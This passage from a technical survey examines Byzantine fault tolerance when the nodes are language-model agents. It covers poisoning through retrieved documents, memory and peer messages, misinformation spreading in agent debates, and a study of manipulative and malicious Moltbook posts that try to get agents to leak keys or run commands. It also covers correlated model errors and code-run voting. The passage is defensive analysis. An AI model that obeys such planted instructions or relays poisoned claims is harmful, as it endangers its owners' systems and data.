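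With four hospitals, the robust rules did not help. On the skin images, they lost less under attack than the plain average did, but the median had started 5.3 points behind the average and ended at about the same level. Centered clipping did better. It shortens any update too far from a reference point instead of dropping it, so an unusual hospital keeps some influence. Without an attacker, it scored within 0.2 points of the plain average on both the breast cancer and the skin data.

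Filters also can't replace the honest data an attacking hospital would have contributed. When the largest skin centre attacked, the equal-weight robust rules lost 11 to 13 points, mostly because that centre's honest data was missing.

Malkani tested rules that weight each hospital in proportion to its data. The largest skin centre then held more than half the weight, so the weighted median copied its update, and the other five gained almost nothing from taking part. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Node 4, which places 0.75 of its trust in node 1, would have the same problem with a trust-weighted median. Malkani recommends filtering updates with equal weights first, then applying the unequal weights only to those that remain.

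### How false content travels under an honest name

Nodes that share text can be poisoned at more points. Poisoned content can arrive in a retrieved document, a software tool's description, the node's own stored memory or a message from a peer. It may be a false statement, which changes what the node believes, or a planted instruction, which the node may carry out as if its owner had given it. Chu cites a 2025 attack that planted false entries in memory through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory, and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts.

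Weighting claims by trust in the sender can fail even when every sender deserves that trust. Suppose node 4 reads a planted review that calls version 2.4 safe and stores that conclusion. A week later node 5 asks for its opinion, and node 4 answers "safe". Node 5 has never heard of the review's author and would have given the review no weight, but it trusts node 4 at 0.8, so it gives the claim a weight of 0.8. If node 5 repeats the claim, the next node weights it only by its trust in node 5.

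### One misled agent among three

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of agents in which none intends to deceive. They had a language model write 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions on everyday reasoning, general knowledge and moral judgement. They then gave a passage to none, one, two or all of three agents running on the same model (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) and let them debate.

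A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually lowered it by at most 6. Whether the false fact appeared as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

The researchers tested whether debate protects a group by comparing it with a majority vote among three independent answers, with the same number of agents misled in each case. When one agent was misled, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions. The group had seemed robust only because the two agents that had not read the false passage outnumbered the one that had. When two or three agents were misled, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points with GLM and GPT-OSS, though less consistently with Llama.

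The misled agent disagreed with the others far more often than other agents did, so it had more chances to win someone over. In any one disagreement, though, the other agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. The others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues also tried two simple defences. The first was a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when they voted and by up to 28 when the last speaker's answer was final. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. The second was an extra agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. This never raised accuracy, probably because the list came after the agents had given their answers.

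These debates used only passages that two other models had rated as misleading, so they show the effect of fairly strong misinformation. They also had no trust weights. Weights might let a misled node with a good record do more damage, as the patient attacker did.

### What agents could read on Moltbook

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) measured how much harmful text agents encounter on an open network. It collected 228,684 Moltbook posts, written by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026, and used a language model to classify them.

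| Class | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 81.72% |
| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft of passwords | 1.48% |
| Harmful, type not given | 0.22% |

The harmful posts add up to 18.28%, but this total is uncertain because most are in the manipulative class, which may be too broad. Human reviewers checked about 400 posts and disagreed with the model most often about that class. The malicious class is more reliable because a security expert reviewed its posts. Many of these posts tried to get agents to hand over access keys, run unknown commands, install untrusted add-ons or send their traffic through a stranger's server. An agent that read 50 random posts would have had a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

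Much of this content appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, so an agent couldn't avoid it by staying away from certain topics. A few accounts could also produce a lot of it. On 31 January, two accounts that one person probably controlled published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Some contained fake system messages with instructions to upvote and follow. Moltbook later added a test to keep out automated posting by humans, but 10a Labs notes that people can get round it.

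The study measured exposure only. It doesn't show how many agents obeyed a planted instruction or passed a false claim on.

### Updates have distances, sentences don't

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need a distance between contributions, and that distance must be related to harm. For model updates, distance is an imperfect sign of harm. For sentences, a program can compute similarity in meaning, but this is a poor guide to truth. In the MELD example, a sentence contradicting a rule was almost as similar to the rule as a paraphrase was. Krum would treat "version 2.4 is safe" and "version 2.4 is unsafe" as near neighbours.

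Averaging also dilutes a bad update, whereas a single instruction that one agent carries out can do all its damage at once. Unlike a list of parameter changes, though, a sentence can come with a reason the reader can check, such as the file and line where node 5 found the script.

Some of the defences can be adapted. When the possible answers come from a fixed list, a majority vote can replace the median, and with one misled agent in three it worked at least as well as debate. Centered clipping could become a limit on how much any one owner can contribute, which would have contained the flood on Moltbook. FoolsGold's penalty for similarity would also have caught that flood, but it is risky for factual claims because honest nodes that have found the truth also agree with each other.

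FLTrust is the hardest method to copy. Its counterpart would be a node that compares each claim with its own evidence on the same question. Node 1 can do this for version 2.4 because it ran the package, but Node 4, the node that needs help, can't.

### What tracking of origins adds

A node that can't check a claim can still consider its source. Suppose nodes 3, 4 and 5 all say "safe" because they read the same planted review, while nodes 1 and 2 say "unsafe" because each ran its own test. In a simple majority vote, "safe" wins by three to two. If every claim carries a provenance record, the receiving node can count the review once, and "unsafe" wins by two to one. The receiving node can also limit a claim's weight to how much it trusts the original source, so that node 4's reputation no longer adds weight to the anonymous review.

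Tracking where text came from also helps against planted instructions. A node could use public posts and retrieved documents as information but never follow instructions in them. To do this, it has to track which parts of its memory came from those sources.

An attacker can try to falsify the record of where a claim came from. Node 6 could falsely say that it ran its own test, and a signature would prove only that node 6 said so. An attacker could also plant three reviews on three websites to create three apparent origins. Even honest nodes may make the record inaccurate, since a model that reads ten documents and writes one sentence may not correctly report which documents influenced that sentence.

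It is not known how far tracking would reduce the harm. Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 found no benchmark that tests attacks that, like the planted review, last from one session to the next.

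## Whether Byzantine guarantees hold when the nodes are language models

Proofs about computers that run a fixed program guarantee that honest nodes won't commit to different decisions, even when some nodes are Byzantine. These proofs make four assumptions that language models may not meet.

| Assumption | Ordinary server | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest nodes follow the protocol | Code fixes every step | A prompt describes the steps, and the model may skip or misread one |
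| Equal inputs give equal outputs | Programmers can ensure this | Wording varies between runs, and sometimes the answer does too |
| At most f nodes fail | Reasonable if failures are unrelated | One hard question can mislead every honest node at once |
| Nodes can compare messages exactly | Two requests match if their digests match | Two different sentences may mean the same thing |

A model that breaks the protocol is by definition a Byzantine node, even if its owner is honest and nobody attacked it. Its failure doesn't disprove any theorem, but it counts toward the fault bound, the maximum number of faulty nodes the protocol can tolerate.

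In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran six families of models at a temperature of 0, which should make a model choose its most likely next word every time. They note that outputs can still vary slightly because of how providers batch requests. In 29 of 12,600 answers, the model's written reasoning favoured one action but its answer named the opposite. At that rate, seven nodes that each take three steps would produce at least one such mismatch in nearly 5% of decisions. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) could tolerate one mismatch, but not if nodes 6 and 7 were already faulty, because they would have reached its limit of two faulty nodes (f = 2).

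### Groups of models that never decide

A group trying to agree may never decide, or it may make a wrong decision, such as one that leaves honest nodes with different values. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) measured these two failures separately. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, the agents sent one another a number with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

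Without any attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3 14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3 8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Mentioning that Byzantine agents might exist lowered Qwen3 14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest agents. Runs succeeded even less often, but nearly all the failed runs reached no decision. For the choice between versions 2.2 and 2.3, this is the safer kind of failure. However, the attackers were weaker than true Byzantine nodes because they had to send every agent the same message.

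The experiment's prompts told the agents to converge but gave them no rule for doing so, so it didn't test a Byzantine protocol. If every agent had adopted the lowest number sent in the first round, all the runs without an attacker would have succeeded almost immediately. The low success rates are therefore evidence against leaving coordination to a prompt, at least with models of this size.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a simple code filter helps language models agree when some agents are attackers. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2, a small model, had to agree on a whole number. With two attackers, well within the one-third limit, they agreed in one of ten runs at the standard temperature. When a filter similar to W-MSR removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each model read the rest, they agreed in all ten runs.

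With six attackers and no filter, the agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. A filter set for six attackers helped even when there were none, raising agreement from six runs in ten to all ten. But the attackers were easy to filter out, because their prompts told them to push towards the extremes and they didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker that proposed values within the honest agents' range could evade the filter.

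### Honest models that react differently to a liar

The experiments by El Mir and colleagues show how much honest nodes can differ. In each of 720 trials, four agents played five rounds of a stag hunt, a game about whether to rely on others. In each round, every agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose the stag got nothing and those who chose the hare got 3. The attacker always said "stag" and hunted a hare.

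In the main group (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), all four hunted the stag in 77% of rounds when there was no attacker and in no rounds when there was one. The zero follows from the rules, since a single hare hunter spoils the hunt. PBFT needs only five of seven nodes to agree, so this result doesn't test the one-third limit.

An owner can't predict what an honest node will do just by knowing that it is honest. In the first round, 98% of the honest agents hunted the stag, but only 43% did so in the second, after the attacker had betrayed them. Mixtral and DeepSeek always switched to the hare for the rest of the game. Qwen and Llama usually returned to the stag at least once, and earned 0.45 points per round, compared with 2.42 for the other two. Hunting a hare guaranteed 3. GPT-4o, which the researchers used in other groups, always switched permanently in four-player games but less than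 half the time in larger ones.

Agents also reacted strongly to wording. When the researchers arranged four agents in a ring and told them they could see only their neighbours' words, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds, even without an attacker. When the researchers hid the same words without telling them, all four cooperated in every round. El Mir and colleagues attribute the low cooperation to suspicion about unseen players rather than to missing information. But the first prompt also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, and the second left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every word, the second style of prompt raised cooperation from 70% to 100%, so it is hard to isolate the effect of suspicion.

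### Why six faulty nodes out of seven do not refute the limit

Zheng and colleagues claim that language models often exceed the one-third limit, because some of their networks still chose the right answer with six faulty nodes out of seven. But they seem to have tested something easier than Byzantine agreement, since their baseline of simple agents with fixed answers also exceeded the limit. When fully connected, those agents tolerated three faulty nodes out of seven.

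The limit means that once a third of the nodes are Byzantine, some attack can defeat any protocol, though not every attack will. The filter in Anand and Pappas's experiment also kept working beyond the limit, and they explain that a stronger attacker might still have defeated it. The faulty nodes in Zheng and colleagues' test were weaker models trying to answer correctly. Agreement among honest nodes is also trivial when only one node is honest, because there is no other honest node to disagree with it.

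Mathematics answers also differ from the generals' orders because a node can check some of them. A node that receives x = 4 as the solution to an equation can substitute it into the equation, but a lieutenant who hears both "attack" and "retreat" can't tell from the words which order the commander gave. When answers can be checked, one correct neighbour is enough, however many wrong answers the node receives. The one-third limit applies when nothing in a value shows it to be wrong, as with the choice between 2.2 and 2.3.

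The password question falls between these cases. Node 5 can prove "unsafe" by naming the file and line, but no single line proves "safe". Checking also doesn't guarantee agreement when several answers are valid. If two different repairs to version 2.4 both pass every test, the owners need a protocol to settle on one, as with 2.2 and 2.3.

### When honest nodes make the same mistake

Suppose seven honest nodes each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, more than two nodes err on the same question in 2.6% of cases:

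1 − (0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵) = 0.026

If all seven nodes run the same model and make the same errors, more than two err in 10% of cases. The difference between independent and identical nodes is much greater when at least five must err to form a wrong quorum. This happens in only about 0.02% of cases with independent nodes but in 10% with identical ones, and all seven identical nodes agree on the wrong answer each time.

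Real groups fall between these extremes. Suppose all seven nodes fail together on 5% of questions, and each also makes enough independent mistakes to bring its own error rate to 10%. More than two nodes then err on 5.4% of questions. Adding nodes of the same kind would reduce the 0.4 percentage points that come from independent mistakes, but all the nodes would still be wrong on the shared 5%.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

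N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of nodes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In that experiment, a market of ten honest agents made correct forecasts 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% of a single agent.

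### How often different models share errors

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

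| Leaderboard | Expected if models picked wrong options at random | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 13% | 42% |
| Helm, 71 models | 33% | 60% |

On a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Replacing a weak model with a strong one will therefore reduce mistakes, but other strong models are more likely to share those that remain. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

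Shared errors also make receiver-side scores less reliable. When one model judged other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Later measurements in narrower fields gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was.

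*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family had no more similar errors than models from different families.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations are harder to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors on that measure, even if neither had any particular bias.

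The choice of baseline matters in all these comparisons, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues. Random choice among wrong options is a low baseline because some wrong options would mislead almost anyone. The baseline affects how much of the shared error is attributed to the models' similarity, but an owner who installs version 2.4 because five mistaken nodes vouched for it loses the passwords whatever caused the error.

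### Independently written programs in 1986 and 2026

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

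In a million further tests, six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the preliminary analysis found that all of these shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Some programmers, for example, forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

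In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when a smaller circle could contain them. Changing the language or the coding agent often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

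### What different models buy

Voting still improved results for Ron and colleagues. They tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. While 56% of single programs had no failures, 68% of groups had none. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

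Diversity therefore protects better against one unusually bad node than against a misunderstanding that all the nodes share. It may add little when all the nodes are good. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Asking for details also helps the correct answer stand out, because nodes that are wrong can then give different answers. If three of seven nodes name the correct file and the other four each name a different wrong one, the correct answer has the most votes, although three votes still fall short of a quorum of five. If the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", all four wrong nodes give the same answer and outvote the other three.

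*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each model family one vote, so that five copies of one model can't outvote two models from other families. That would help against near-identical copies, but not in a case like the numerical estimates, where errors were as similar across families as within them.

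Running different models on the nodes may also make an attack harder. If all seven nodes run one model, a planted instruction that fools one will probably fool the rest. This supports Castro and Liskov's advice to run different software on each node, although the models are unlikely to be fully independent because their training data overlaps.

### Letting ordinary code run the vote

One response is to let models propose claims but have ordinary code run the protocol. Each model writes its claim once, its node signs the exact text, and the code sends, counts and stores it. No other node has to reproduce the text, so it doesn't matter that the model might word it differently next time. The code follows the protocol deterministically and compares texts by their digests.

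The tests of agreement support this approach. Agents failed when a prompt left them to work out how to agree, and did much better when code filtered what they read. With code running the whole vote, a model could no longer miscount, fail to stop or start distrusting the others halfway through. But code can't make it safe to assume that few nodes will fail at once.

The case for new protocols starts from the fact that code can't compare the meanings of sentences. Suppose node 1 writes "unsafe on a connected machine", node 5 writes "unsafe, it sends out passwords" and node 3 writes "safe on a machine with no connection". Code would count three different claims with one vote each, although all three could be true. To find agreement here, a language model has to judge which sentences mean the same thing.

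This judgement can undermine the quorum proof, which relies on honest nodes not voting for two different values. Node 5 might honestly accept "unsafe on a connected machine" as close enough to both "unsafe" and "safe on a machine with no connection". It could then help one quorum approve "unsafe" and another approve "safe on a machine with no connection".

Rounding had made correct programs appear to disagree in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer a function that treated nearly equal numbers as equal. Four programs then used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with this function, comparing cosines gave wrong results in borderline cases. Sentences have far more borderline cases than angles. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and answers to future work.

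The two approaches can work in sequence. Models discuss a draft until one of them proposes a final text, and code then counts yes-or-no votes on that exact text. All honest nodes that reach a decision will agree on the same text, though they may interpret it differently. If the text is "safe for normal use", one owner may install the package on a test machine and another on the payroll server.

Code should run the vote when there are few options and a split would do serious harm, such as when choosing between 2.2 and 2.3, releasing a payment or removing a node. For a question of fact, the owners should first check whatever evidence they can, because a vote doesn't correct shared errors. They can also require more votes for the riskier answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to set such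 thresholds when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. But if the seven owners required six votes for "safe", nodes 6 and 7 could block an urgent repair.

Agreement on meaning suits plans, summaries and contract drafts, where nodes need to combine ideas and can correct a misunderstanding later. The seven owners could let their models negotiate a joint report on what version 2.4 does. But an order to replace version 2.4 on every machine should name one exact file, and code should count the votes.
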